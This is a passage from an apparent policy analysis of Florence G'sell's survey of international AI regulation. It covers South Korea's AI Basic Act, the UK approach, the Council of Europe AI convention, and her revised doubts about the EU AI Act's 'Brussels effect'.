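- South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. G'sell describes it as "very basic", with transparency duties, a few provisions on the riskiest systems and much lighter requirements than Europe's.
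- The United Kingdom relied on its existing regulators and an AI safety institute, and it still has no general AI law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do not expect to build the largest models. They develop applications using models from abroad, often open Chinese ones, so their regulators concentrate on applications too. This complicates her case for regulating the technology, because a government gains little from imposing duties on model developers if they are all abroad and would rather leave its market than comply.

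Most international agreements on AI are voluntary. The main exception in G'sell's survey is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which she calls the first legally binding AI treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its treaties. The convention requires governments to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain. It is weakest on the private sector, because the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan pushed to leave companies out, and the compromise lets each country either apply the treaty to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". It does not cover national defence. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed in September 2024, but the treaty takes effect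 only after five ratifications, which it had not received by the end of 2025.

### G'sell's change of view on the Brussels effect

In 2024 G'sell expected the AI Act to shape AI rules far beyond Europe, an influence known as the Brussels effect. She writes in the executive summary that the Act "may set a new international standard", as the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) had done, and in the chapter on national rules she calls this likely. She expected this because the Act covers any AI service that people use in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and she thought it impractical for companies to build separate models for separate markets. She also saw Brazil and Canada borrowing from the Act.

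By the time of the interview she had changed her mind, and said that the Brussels effect "is not going to materialize" for the AI Act. She blamed Trump's efforts to dismantle European rules and pressure inside Europe, where Mario Draghi had singled out the Act as a burden in his 2024 report on competitiveness. The Digital Omnibus was apparently still a proposal when she said this, so its adoption in July 2026 strengthens her point about Europe's retreat.

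Her new reasons address only part of her old argument. American pressure and European hesitation may well discourage other governments from copying the Act, but they don't explain why companies would stop finding it convenient to sell one product everywhere. That part of the argument was weak from the start, since OpenAI and Google already kept ChatGPT and Gemini out of mainland China. A company that finds a market's rules too burdensome can stay out or release its product there later.

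G'sell also doubts that the Act can make developers respect European copyright holders' wishes when they train a model abroad. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, includes this requirement, but a recital cannot extend the law it explains.

European rules probably still have some influence on companies. A developer that has signed the code of practice must assess a model's risks before releasing it in Europe, and would have little reason to ignore the results elsewhere. But California now also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much of their testing is due to European rules.
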